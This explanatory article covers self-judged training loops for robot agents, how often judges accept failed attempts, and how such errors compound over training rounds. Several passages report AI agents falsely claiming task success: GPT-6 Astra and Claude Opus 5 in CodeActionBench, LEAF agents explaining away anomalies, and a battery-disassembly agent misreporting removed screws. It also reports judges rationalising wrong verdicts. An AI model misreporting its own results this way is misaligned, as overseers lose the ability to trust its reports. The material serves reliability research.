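# Training embodied agents on attempts they have judged successful themselves: how labelling errors spread from round to round

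## How an agent is trained on attempts it has judged itself

A robot can learn from its own practice. People first train it on demonstrations. It then tries a task many times, and a model sorts the recordings into successes and failures. The recordings labelled as successes become new training data. This saves people much of the work of demonstrating and labelling, but any failure the model mistakes for a success also becomes training data.

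For example, a robot arm might practise putting a cube in a tray. On one attempt, it lowers the cube between the tray's edges and stops with its fingers still closed around it. A vision-language model (which takes images and text and returns text) then judges from the last camera image whether the cube is in the tray. It appears to be, so the model returns "success". The recording joins the training set as an example of how to do the task, although the arm never let go of the cube. After training on such recordings, the arm will stop with closed fingers a little more often, and the last images of those attempts will look just as convincing.

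### The loop and its terms

The policy is the model that chooses the robot's actions, based on the instruction and the data from its cameras and other sensors. An attempt is one recorded run at a task, also called a trajectory, rollout or episode. The judge is whatever is used to decide whether an attempt succeeded, which may be a vision-language model, a short program or a number that the policy itself outputs. An attempt is a true success if the robot did what the instruction asked, regardless of the judge's verdict. In experiments, either a person watching the robot or a simulator with the exact position of every object usually determines true success.

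A judge can accept a failed attempt, which is a false positive, or reject a successful one, which is a false negative. Its true-positive rate is the share of real successes it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of real failures it accepts. Suppose a robot arm makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 30. A judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% accepts 27 of the successes and 14 of the 70 failures. Judged success, the share of all attempts that the judge accepts, is then 41%, while true success is 30%. About a third of the accepted attempts, 14 of the 41, are failures.

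For this reason, some experimenters measure success separately from the judgements used in training. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a robot practises eight tasks while a vision-language model judges the outcomes. The success rate, as judged by the model, reached 70.4% by the end of training. To measure progress independently, people assessed 20 further attempts per task at each checkpoint, and none of those attempts entered the training data.

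The simplest way to learn from accepted attempts is filtered imitation, also called filtered behaviour cloning: the policy learns to reproduce the attempts that the judge accepted and ignores the others. Write v = 1 for an accepted attempt and v = 0 for a rejected one. Training then minimises

loss = − Σ v · log π(a | o, g),

summed over every recorded time step, where π(a | o, g) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a, for observation o and goal g. The verdict v is the only place where the quality of the attempt enters. Everything the robot did in an accepted attempt counts as correct, fumbles included.

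One pass of the loop is a round:

1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts, each under an instruction.
2. The judge receives the record of each attempt, often only its last image, and accepts or rejects it. The label enters here.
3. Accepted attempts join the training set. Rejected ones drop out, or get a new goal that fits what the robot did achieve.
4. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already trained model, raises the probability of the actions in the accepted attempts. This is the first use of the label, and a false positive now counts as a demonstration.
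5. The new policy goes back to step 1. Its attempts resemble those that the judge accepted earlier, so the old labels also influence which situations the judge meets next. If the designers retrain the judge on the collected data, the labels have a third use.

*VLAW* (2026) follows this scheme but has the policy practise inside a world model, a network that generates what the robot's cameras would show after each action. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, attempts on the real robot are used to update the world model and the judge. In the second, the judge labels the generated attempts, and the policy trains on those labelled successful.

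People often describe the agent in such systems as "judging itself". This can refer to at least three arrangements, which differ in how much the judge and the policy have in common.

### The policy's own predictions as judge

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, derived the judge from the policy. They started from PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on recorded demonstrations with two objectives. The first was ordinary imitation, in which the model predicts the recorded action from the image and the goal. The second was to predict the steps to go, the number of time steps left until the demonstration reached the goal. This needs no extra labelling, since the number can be counted from each recording.

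For each image the network gives a probability to every possible number of remaining steps. The mean of that distribution, written d(o, g), supplies both a verdict and a reward:

success if d(o, g) ≤ s, where s is a very small number of steps;

reward for an action = d(before the action) − d(after it).

If the prediction falls from 12 steps to 9, the action gets a reward of 3. If the robot drops a peg and the prediction jumps from 9 to 30, the reward is -21. The predictions can be quite sensitive. In one simulated attempt, the predicted distribution spread out as soon as a socket began to slip out of a gripper, although the slip was barely visible and only one wrist camera showed it.

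Before practice starts, one copy of the trained network is frozen to serve as the judge, while another becomes the policy and continues learning. Both copies come from the same training run but sometimes from different points in it, because the network may reach its best imitation and its best steps-to-go predictions at different times. An attempt ends when the frozen copy signals success, when time runs out, or when a human operator stops it. The policy then learns by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, with the loss −c · R · log π(a | o, g) for each action. R is the sum of the rewards from that action onwards, with later rewards counting less, and c is a constant. Replacing c · R with the verdict v would give the filtered-imitation loss described earlier. Unlike the verdict, the steps-to-go reward grades every action individually and can also lower the probability of a bad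 one.

The success rule may wrongly accept a cube that is still in the gripper. In a demonstration, the images just before the fingers open are only a step or two from the end, so a network that has learned correctly will predict a very small number for them, which may fall within a threshold of a few steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues nevertheless found the rule robust, and much more reliable than training the network to output success or failure directly. The choice of s probably deserves more care on tasks where success depends on the last step than on tasks where nearly finishing is good enough.

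The reward also has a conservative side. Reinforcement learning uses the word value, V, for the total reward that some policy can expect from a given situation. If every step before the goal costs 1, then −d is the value for whoever produced the demonstrations. With a discount factor γ, which was 0.9 here, the reward splits into two parts:

reward = (1 − γ) · V(after) + [γ · V(after) − V(before)].

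The bracketed part is a shaping term, a known way to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The other part rewards the policy for being in situations from which the demonstrators finished quickly. Practice therefore tends to keep the robot in situations where the demonstrators were competent, which are also the ones the judge has data about. The judge has little data about other situations, and Ghasemipour and colleagues describe a main difficulty as failures that appear in no demonstration and have no recorded recovery.

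Practice still raised success considerably in the main test, LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table on spoken-style instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". On real robots, imitation alone reached about 62% to 63% success, whether it used a fifth of the demonstrations or four fifths. Practice raised both policies to between 87% and 88%. The number of practice attempts was only about 3% of the number of demonstrations for this kind of task in the full dataset. Each experiment took some 20 hours on three or four robots, with one person watching all of them. In a simulated version, 10% more robot time spent on practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

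The method also worked on objects that had not appeared in the robot training of either the policy or the judge. The team replaced the blocks with a single plastic banana, which tends to spin when the arm pushes it off-centre. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at the middle or the tips.

How well this worked evidently depended a great deal on the judge's pretraining. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the effect in simulation by keeping the policy the same and changing the judge. A judge with the same architecture but randomly initialised weights gave erratic results and hardly any improvement when demonstrations were few. A judge whose vision and language parts had only been pretrained separately did better, but still clearly worse than one that started from PaLI. The PaLI-based judge led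 to better policies with a fifth of the demonstrations than the separately pretrained judge did with four fifths.

In a simulated task where two arms insert a peg into a socket, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end. The team therefore added a small bonus whenever the simulator registered true success, so the result on this task does not rest on the model's own predictions alone. Practising after performance had peaked could also lower the success rate. The team suspects that the policy over-optimises the reward, but leaves the cause open. Freezing the judge prevents it from drifting, but also leaves its errors uncorrected when the policy starts to find situations that it scores too generously.

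### A separate frozen model as judge

SOAR, an earlier system, kept the judge separate from the policy. In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) used it to run five small robot arms for a few weeks. People chose the objects and listed possible tasks for each scene. CogVLM, an openly available vision-language model, then identified from the current image which tasks remained to be done, and SOAR picked the one that the robot had attempted least. Nobody had to put the objects back between attempts, because the system could always propose another task starting from their new positions.

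Five times in each attempt, an image-editing model generated a picture of the scene a little closer to the goal, and the policy had 20 time steps to make the real scene match it. GPT-4 turned the written instructions into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the green block in the brown bowl?", and CogVLM answered them from the final image. GPT-4 then reduced CogVLM's wordy replies to true or false. Only accepted attempts went into training.

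SOAR often used the same question to judge an attempt and to choose the next one. A wrong "yes" could therefore add a failed attempt to the training data and also lead SOAR to propose taking a block out of the bowl when the block had never been in it.

The full collection contained 30,582 attempts. The improvement experiment used a subset from ten scenes, collected over about 120 robot hours. It included 4,680 accepted attempts, with 2,056 from one scene and only 46 from another. For each scene, Zhou and colleagues retrained the policy on the original demonstrations plus the accepted attempts from that scene. The average success rate roughly doubled, from 28% to 57%. They also trained a single policy on the data from all ten scenes and tested it on three of them, where it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the scene-specific policies.

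This happened even though a hand check found many failures among the attempts that CogVLM had accepted. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training the policy on images the robot actually reached, which makes a wrong verdict less harmful. The comparison covers only one pass of the loop, with one policy before practice and one after, so it does not show what the same errors would do over five or ten rounds.

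### A success test that an agent writes

The judge can also be a program written by a language model. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave this job to coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code on their own. People supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and set the required accuracy and speed. The agent then looked for a test that separated the successes from the failures. For pushing a pin into a hole 4 mm wide, the test combined visual alignment, gripper height and an estimate of the contact force. For threading a zip tie, the test used two cameras to check that the strap passed through the head, because a strap in front of the head can look as if it passes through when seen from a single angle.

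The test is revised in response to human assessment and then frozen. Coding agents then rewrite the robot's training code, run it, and keep the changes that raise the success rate as measured by the test. They may use imitation, reinforcement learning or hand-written control rules. The team reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as organising pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. Each run allowed up to eight retries, so the figure reflects the robot's ability to succeed by trying again as well as its precision.

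Here the policy and the judge are different programs, but the same kind of agent develops both. Freezing the test keeps the agent from making it easier later, but doesn't correct mistakes that were there from the start. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a November 2026 survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues, notes that a frozen test passes its errors on to every change it judges, and that only the zip-tie test was checked against a separate set of labelled examples. Similarly, *VerifierBench* (2026) points out that for agents that work purely in software, a faulty test can reward the same violation again and again.

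### Where the idea comes from

Researchers used this loop in semi-supervised learning, where only some of the examples have labels, before they used it to train robots. They train a classifier on the labelled examples, let it label the rest, and train it again on both. This is called self-training, and the labels the classifier produces are called pseudo-labels. The method works when most pseudo-labels are right, but training treats the wrong ones as correct, so the classifier learns from its own mistakes.

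Researchers applied a version of this method to language models, with an outside check. STaR, in 2022, had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the right answer. Bad reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, but the model did not decide which answers were correct. ReST, in 2023, alternated between generating a large batch of outputs and fine-tuning on those that scored well. Dong and colleagues trace the training loops of today's embodied agents to this work, which became established on tasks whose answers a computer could check.

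Robots rarely have such an answer key. RoboCat, a 2023 policy that imitates demonstrations of many tasks, made further attempts on its own, and its developers labelled each attempt with the goal it had actually reached and added it to the training data. But according to Zhou and colleagues, RoboCat needed 500 to 1,000 human demonstrations of each task it was to improve on, and these were also used to train a separate reward function for each task. SOAR was partly an attempt to avoid this reliance on people.

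### Why people use such loops, and how far they have come

The main reason for training an agent on attempts it has judged itself is to save human time. Someone who demonstrates a task by remote control occupies one robot for the whole demonstration, whereas in the LanguageTable experiments one person could look after four robots, stepping in only when a block fell off the table or the blocks needed shuffling. Judging attempts also takes effort. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and finds that verdicts tend to be less credible the easier they are to get. A person's verdict is the closest to what the task was meant to achieve, but people can judge only a limited number of attempts. A signal from inside the policy takes almost no effort to get, but it reflects the task only indirectly. Mathematics and programming have easy,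 well-defined checks, but checking whether a cube is in a tray requires a person or a machine to look, usually through a camera.

As of late 2026, the loop clearly works where a reliable check exists. Dong and colleagues describe PEAR, which trains a general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters to move a robot arm, using the simulator's record of success and no demonstrations. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the model's success rate rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. It then completed 60% of trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never trained on, where the untrained model completed none. The verdicts used in training came from a simulator that tracks where every object is, so PEAR is evidence for learning from practice but offers little evidence about self-judgement.

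The survey's evidence from real robots with a model as judge comes from a few tasks. Dong and colleagues compare 18 systems that retrain a robot's policy on its own experience, and by their account only two have the safeguard of testing the new policy before keeping it. One checks whether the new policy fixes the failure that prompted the retraining, and the other checks whether it performs at least as well as the old one.

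In 2026 general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 began to issue low-level robot commands directly, so the same model can now be both policy and judge, moving the arm and reporting whether the job is finished. The survey finds that such models often report a task as done when it is not. GPT-6 Astra, for example, counted a mug as hung on its peg because the two overlapped in the camera image, a mistake much like the one with the cube in the closed gripper.

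## How often judges mistake failure for success

A judge can let failures into the training data or keep successes out, and a single accuracy figure does not show which of these it does more often. The figure can also mislead. If 80% of the recordings in a test show failures, a judge that always answers "failure" is right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often use balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight:

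balanced accuracy = ½ · [true-positive rate + (1 − false-positive rate)].

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, as does one that guesses at random. A perfect judge scores 1.

### Thirteen judges on the same recordings

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) used this measure to compare thirteen vision-language judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen public collections. Twelve collections come from real robots and two from simulation, and all show arms with two-fingered grippers working at a table. The team kept the original labels and inspected about a quarter of the recordings by hand. Three quarters of the failures happened in ordinary operation, whereas most earlier tests used failures that researchers had staged or edited into recordings of successes. A judge may recognise such failures by traces of the staging.

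Each judge decided from the instruction and the recording whether the attempt had succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.75 and GPT-4o at 0.69. Scores varied widely between collections. On one with staged grasping and positioning errors, Gemini scored 0.90 and Gemma 0.95. On another, where people steered a robot to assemble small parts, no judge scored above 0.60 and the average was 0.52.

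The effect of a judge with a score of 0.77 on training depends on whether it mostly accepts failures or rejects successes. In the earlier example, a robot succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. A lenient judge that accepts 90% of the successes and 36% of the failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.77. It accepts 27 successes and 25 failures, so almost half of the new training data is mislabelled. A strict judge that accepts 64% of the successes and 10% of the failures also scores 0.77, but it accepts 19 successes and only 7 failures.

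Fine-tuning a model to detect robot failures did not help. Five of the thirteen judges were specialists trained this way, and each scored lower than the general model it started from, two of them by no more than 0.003. One specialist, RoboFAC-7B, was tested on 30 failures and 30 successes from its developers' dataset. It rejected all the failures but also 28 of the successes. The developers had published an accuracy of 80.6%, but almost 80% of their test recordings were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done about as well. Another specialist, Guardian, beat its base model on the two collections its developers had built, but on the other eleven it scored 0.596, against 0.639 for the base model.

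### A lean towards success

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, describe a tendency of multimodal models to approve flawed attempts, which they call agreement bias. They measured it on about 1,300 attempts by software agents on simulated websites and a simulated desktop computer. Each judge saw the full sequence of screenshots and actions and chose between success, partial success and failure, and only "success" counted as acceptance. The team determined true success using scripts with access to the internal state of the website or computer, after correcting mistakes in the website scripts.

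Across fourteen judge configurations, the judges accepted 80% to 96% of the successes but detected only 34% to 78% of the failures. The paper's summary gives failure detection "as low as 50%", but weaker models scored below that. GPT-5 detected the most failures, yet it still accepted 22% of all failures as successes. The models date from 2025, and the stronger ones generally did better.

Changing how the team asked the question made little difference or made things worse. With its standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47% of the failures on the websites. Letting it reason at length raised this to 55%. Offering only "success" and "failure", without the middle option, lowered it to 36%. A majority vote over eight answers from the same model gave 48%. Voting helps when most individual answers are right, but a single answer about a failed attempt on the websites was slightly more likely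 to be wrong than right.

The judges often justified the wrong verdict in their written reasoning. In one task, an agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched for those words, put the first result in the basket and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge wrote that the agent had added the cheapest matching product and completed all the necessary steps. When the team asked the model how such a purchase is usually made, without showing it the attempt, it listed sorting by price and checking out. The model could produce the relevant criteria but had not applied them when judging the attempt. The team's remedy, self-grounded verification, builds on this observation.

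The study's small robot experiment instead tested whether a judge could steer a simulated arm. The arm had to insert a hook into a base and then hang a tool on it, and the policy replanned its next movements whenever the judge flagged a problem. With the ordinary judge, the share of trials that completed at least one step rose from 68% to 78%, but the share that completed both fell from 24% to 16%. The fall in trials completing both steps was from 12 to 8 out of 50, which could easily be chance.

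Other robot systems give more direct evidence of the same tendency to accept failures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, collects several cases. The judge in a system called Thea gives a verdict with supporting evidence after each manipulation. It agreed with the true outcome at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, and all of its errors were false positives. RoboTwin 2.0, which generates simulated training data, uses a vision-language model to observe the robot's attempts. By the survey's reading of the published results, this observer accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. Its overall accuracy of 43.1% on 130 runs implies that it accepted 16 of the 29 successful ones. It therefore accepted a slightly higher share of the failures than of the successes, so training on the runs it accepted would have been no better than training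 on a random selection.

### Judging one's own attempts

Andrade and colleagues also varied which model made the attempts and which one judged them. The table shows what share of the failures on the simulated websites each judge detected when given the standard prompt.

| Model behind the agent | Agent's true success | Failures detected by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Failures detected by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
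|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 47% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 63% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 63% | 42% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash detected far fewer failures in its own attempts than in those of the other two models. Nearly all of this difference seems to come from the strength of its agent, which was the strongest of the three, rather than from bias towards its own work. Failure detection was 16 points lower on Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempts than on GPT-4o's when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and 14 points lower when the judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had produced none of the attempts being compared.

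On attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, two judges from other developers, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, detected 52% and 49% of the failures, hardly more than the 47% that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected itself. Across all judges, the detection rate ranged from 26% for a smaller Gemini model to 71% for GPT-5. These results suggest that the judge's capability matters more than whether it is a different model from the agent. Andrade and colleagues similarly conclude that using a judge from another model family is not enough to remove the bias.

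A strong agent's failures are probably harder to detect because they look more like successes. On the simulated desktop, three judges detected on average 41% of the failures in attempts of ten steps or fewer, but 89% in attempts of more than thirty steps, where the agent was often visibly lost.

These comparisons are limited because the judges never saw any text written by the agent, and such text can mislead them. Li and colleagues report an experiment in which Zhao and Yang showed judges video clips of a robot losing progress. Gemini, Qwen and GPT judges all abandoned correct verdicts more often when the researchers added a false report of progress to the log than when they added a neutral line. The difference was 10 to 35 percentage points. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect.

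### Agents that report their own success

A model that both controls a robot and reports the result has access to everything it planned and wrote during the attempt. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such reports are. Agents operated a simulated two-armed robot by writing and running programs, using camera images and other feedback. To end an attempt, an agent called a function and stated whether the task had succeeded. A hidden program then checked the outcome in the simulator without telling the agent. Each agent attempted each of the 25 tasks three times.

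GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts and falsely claimed success in three of those 20 (15%). Claude Opus 5 failed 38 attempts with the benchmark's standard control software and claimed success in 13 of them (34%). When it ran in Claude Code, a coding tool, it failed 41 and claimed success in 11 (27%). Many of the other failed attempts hit a time or tool-call limit before the agent made any claim. When Opus 5 made a claim about a failed attempt, it was wrong about half the time with either kind of software. Only two of the 126 successful attempts by these three agents ended with a report of failure.

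If someone fine-tuned a policy on every attempt that the agent reported as successful, failures would make up 5% of the training attempts with Astra and about 27% with Opus 5. Astra's share is lower partly because it is less likely to report a failed attempt as successful, and partly because it fails less often.

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 40 simulated tasks in which the obvious approach fails for a hidden reason, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns anticlockwise. Here, too, the agent had to state whether it had finished and explain why. When the failure was hard to see, the agents often noted in their reasoning that something looked odd, explained it away and claimed success. This is the same pattern as with the deodorant, except that the agent was defending its own attempt.

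Agents also falsely report success on real hardware. Li and colleagues describe an agent that used a gantry robot to take apart electric-vehicle batteries. In one operating mode, 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task were false reports of success. The agent's inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in place.

### Accurate judges and unfamiliar robots

Some judges do considerably better, at least under certain conditions. RoboReward 8B is a vision-language model fine-tuned to grade robot attempts from 1 to 5. According to the survey, its grades were off by an average of 0.665 points when its developers tested it on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. This was the smallest error of 22 models, although GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.691.

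RoboReward's grades, though imperfect, were good enough to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning. The arm's success rate at picking up and placing an object rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when people supplied the rewards. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% with human rewards. With a general robotics model from Google as the judge, the arm reached only 10% on picking and placing and 45% on the drawer.

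However, RoboReward 8B had a balanced accuracy of only 0.62 on the recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues collected. Even on 100 recordings from its own developers' benchmark, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 3 Flash. It also accepted all 30 attempts in a collection that contained only failures. A yes-or-no test may not suit a model trained to give grades, but a loop that filters attempts needs a yes-or-no verdict on each one.

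Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a model specifically to judge whether a robot's attempt succeeded. RoboJev-27B receives the instruction, ten images from the main camera and, where available, the last image from each of the other cameras, and outputs a probability of success. Chen fine-tuned it on 52,598 recorded attempts, including some by the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The test had three parts: 268 new attempts by the SO-101, 459 attempts from laboratories and robot set-ups not in the fine-tuning data, and 135 videos shared online by robot users. On the shared videos, RoboJev was right 93.3% of the time, about as often as the general-purpose models. The table gives balanced accuracy on the other two parts.

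| Judge | SO-101 arm | Other laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Its base model, same images | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four images | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, four images | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, four images | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Fine-tuning improved the judge by seven points on the familiar arm and not at all on the recordings from other laboratories. The general-purpose models, which Chen had not fine-tuned on either set, also did worse on those recordings, by 14 to 18 points, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the fine-tuned judge's drop. The recordings from other laboratories were probably harder to judge. Chen had also looked at the test sets while developing the model, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

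On the unfamiliar recordings, RoboJev often underestimated the probability of success. As a filter, such a judge would reject good attempts more than it would admit bad ones. RoboJev and RoboFAC-7B, which rejected almost everything, show that the bias towards judging attempts successful is common but not universal, so a designer has to measure it for the judge and robot in question.

A judge that is accurate on average can still be poor at detecting a particular kind of failure. The reward model Robometer, for instance, separates successes from failures fairly well overall but does worse than chance when the robot has handled the wrong object.

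### Where the errors come from

Success often depends on physical contact that is hard to see. The evidence that a peg is fully in its hole, or that a gripper's fingers are touching an object, may take up only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether a closer view would help by having a model mark the part of the image needed to judge success, then showing the judge only that part. Gemini 3 Flash's average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, as 223 wrong verdicts were corrected and 160 correct ones became wrong. In one simulated collection with a wide view, the score rose by almost 11 points.

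In the assembly collection, the closer view raised the score only from 0.567 to 0.591. Small details being hard to see in a large image therefore explains some of the errors, but not most of those that involve contact. Four of the fourteen collections include recordings of force or sound, which might reveal contact directly, but none of the judges received them.

The viewing angle causes other mistakes. In one recording, a robot had to put grapes in a box. From one camera the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, received all three views and still labelled the attempt a success, so extra cameras evidently help only if the judge compares the views.

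Judging from the last image alone also discards evidence. When RoboJev saw only the final images, its score for ranking successes above failures fell from 0.890 to 0.776 on the unfamiliar recordings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This matters for systems like SOAR, which judged each attempt from its final image.

Sometimes the recording or the instruction is too unclear to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Chen's 135 shared videos, for example, come from a set of 200. The labeller could not tell whether the attempt had succeeded in the other 65, and Chen left those out of the accuracy figures. Navasardyan and colleagues also left out attempts that the original labels described as partly successful or nearly complete. A robot in practice will produce many such attempts, so judges will probably do worse in a training loop than in these tests.

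Instructions can also fail to say what counts as success. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 413 failed simulated attempts by one strong agent. Of these, 79 involved a requirement that the instruction did not mention, and in 19 the success test contradicted the instruction. It is also debatable whether a toy lying at the mouth of a drawer is in the drawer. Gemma-4-31B's reasoning included this question but no answer to it, and the model accepted the attempt.

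A judge's verdict can depend on how the instruction is worded. Li and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-5.1 graded real robot attempts from 1 to 5 under several phrasings of the same instruction. When only individual words changed, 15.3% of the attempts received a failing grade of 1 or 2 under one phrasing and a passing grade of 4 or 5 under another. When the phrasing switched between describing the action and describing the goal, the share rose to 30.0%. Models built specifically to compute rewards for robots graded much more consistently.

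Tuning the question put to a judge can make it reject more failures, but also more successes. In another experiment that the survey cites, a judge with a generic question accepted 26.1% of the failures in a task of picking up and placing a can. After the researchers optimised the question on three demonstrations, the judge accepted none of the failures in the test clips, but only 68.8% of the successes.

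None of this explains why judges so often settle doubtful cases in favour of success. In an informal reading of Gemma-4-31B's errors, Navasardyan and colleagues found that the model tended to assume success unless something proved failure. Its reasoning about one failed stack of objects ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." The model wrote more on average when it was wrong than when it was right, so too little reasoning does not seem to be the problem. Andrade and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias towards success comes partly from training models on human ratings, which may teach them to please people as well as to be accurate.

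Finally, the judge may make the same mistake that led the agent to fail. In one of the website tasks, the agent and the judge both miscounted the objects in a picture, so the judge accepted the wrong answer. Similarly, when a model writes both a task and the program that checks it, the program will approve the wrong outcome every time if the model misunderstands the task.

Using several models offers some protection against this, because they don't all make the same mistakes. On average, for any two of the thirteen judges, both were wrong on only 28% of the recordings that at least one got wrong. Yet a majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, and cost about three times as much. On the assembly recordings, the vote scored 0.55.

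## What repeated selection does to labelling errors

SOAR's single round of training showed that a judge can accept some failures without ruining the policy trained on its labels. Over several rounds, the result depends on both how many failures the judge accepts and which ones.

### One round of selection

Let p be the true success rate, T the judge's true-positive rate and F its false-positive rate. Out of all attempts, a share pT succeed and pass the judge, and a share (1 − p)F fail and pass it anyway. Failures therefore make up this much of the accepted data:

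false share = (1 − p)F / [pT + (1 − p)F].

The share of failures in the accepted data depends heavily on how often the policy succeeds. For a judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3125, that share is about 4% when the policy succeeds in 90% of its attempts, 34% when it succeeds in 40%, and 87% when it succeeds in 5%. The same judge therefore does the most damage on the tasks the robot is worst at, which are often the ones it most needs to practise. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation between success rate and share of failures for language models, in the special case where the verifier accepts every correct answer.

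Now suppose that fine-tuning works perfectly, so that the new policy produces the accepted kinds of attempt in exactly the proportions found in the accepted data. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), then change by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × T/F.

After n rounds, the odds have been multiplied by (T/F)ⁿ. The per-round factor T/F can differ even between judges with the same balanced accuracy. For the two earlier judges with a score of 0.77, it is 2.5 for the lenient one (T = 0.9, F = 0.36) and 6.4 for the strict one (T = 0.64, F = 0.1). For the RoboTwin 2.0 observer, which accepted failures slightly more often than successes, it is 0.91, so repeated training on its labels would slowly make a policy worse.

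The rule for a perfect refit comes from reinforcement learning. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that fits each new policy to the old policy's actions, weighted by the reward that followed. It proves that each action's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the reward expected after that action and divided by the average reward expected in that situation. If the reward is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, the expected reward is the chance of acceptance. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly describes fine-tuning on accepted outputs as fitting a model to their distribution, and gives STaR and ReST as examples.

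This idealised loop assumes that the policy makes unlimited attempts in each round, that it can imitate any mixture of behaviour exactly, and that the judge's acceptance rates stay fixed. It also assumes that outcomes depend on the policy's choices and not on luck. If a cube bounces into the tray by accident, copying the throw won't reliably repeat the success.

### Same error rates, different results

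*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a labelling error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is actually correct, and systematic if it also depends on what the output contains. The difference matters little in the first round but much more in later rounds.

A robot succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and the judge has T = 0.9 and F = 0.3125. In one version the errors are random, so every failure has the same 31.25% chance of acceptance. In the other version there are two kinds of failure. Obvious failures, such as a cube left on the table, make up 45% of all attempts, and the judge accepts 10% of them. Hidden failures, such as a cube held low in the tray by a closed gripper, make up 15%, and the judge accepts 95% of them. The overall false-positive rate is the same as before:

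F = (0.45 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.95) / 0.60 = 0.3125.

Testing the judge on the robot's first batch of attempts would give the same figures in both versions. The table shows what happens when each round ends with a perfect refit.

| Refits so far | True success, random errors | Judged success, random errors | True success, hidden failures | Judged success, hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 54.8% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
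| 1 | 65.8% | 69.9% | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 81.0% | 69.8% | 90.7% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 86.5% | 69.3% | 91.4% |

True success rises to 94.1% with random errors, but with hidden failures it stalls just below 70% and then starts to fall. Judged success is nevertheless higher with hidden failures (91.4%) than with random errors (86.5%), so anyone who used it to choose between the two policies would pick the worse one.

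The results differ because every round multiplies the share of each kind of outcome by that outcome's own acceptance rate, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. Before rescaling, three rounds give:

- successes: 0.40 × 0.90³ = 0.292
- obvious failures: 0.45 × 0.10³ = 0.0005
- hidden failures: 0.15 × 0.95³ = 0.129

The obvious failures have almost disappeared, and hidden failures now make up 31% of all attempts, twice their original share. The false-positive rate of 31.25% was an average over the original mix of failures. If it were measured again after each refit, it would be 75%, then 92%, then 95%, even though the judge would give every image the same score as before.

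*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions for a kind of failure to become more common. It grows relative to successes if the judge accepts it more often than successes, and it grows as a share of all attempts if the judge accepts it more often than the average attempt. The judge at first accepts 54.8% of all attempts, so successes and hidden failures both become more common as obvious failures are filtered out. After two refits, nearly all the obvious failures are gone and the average acceptance rate is 90.7%. The judge accepts 90% of successes, slightly below that average, so their share begins to shrink.

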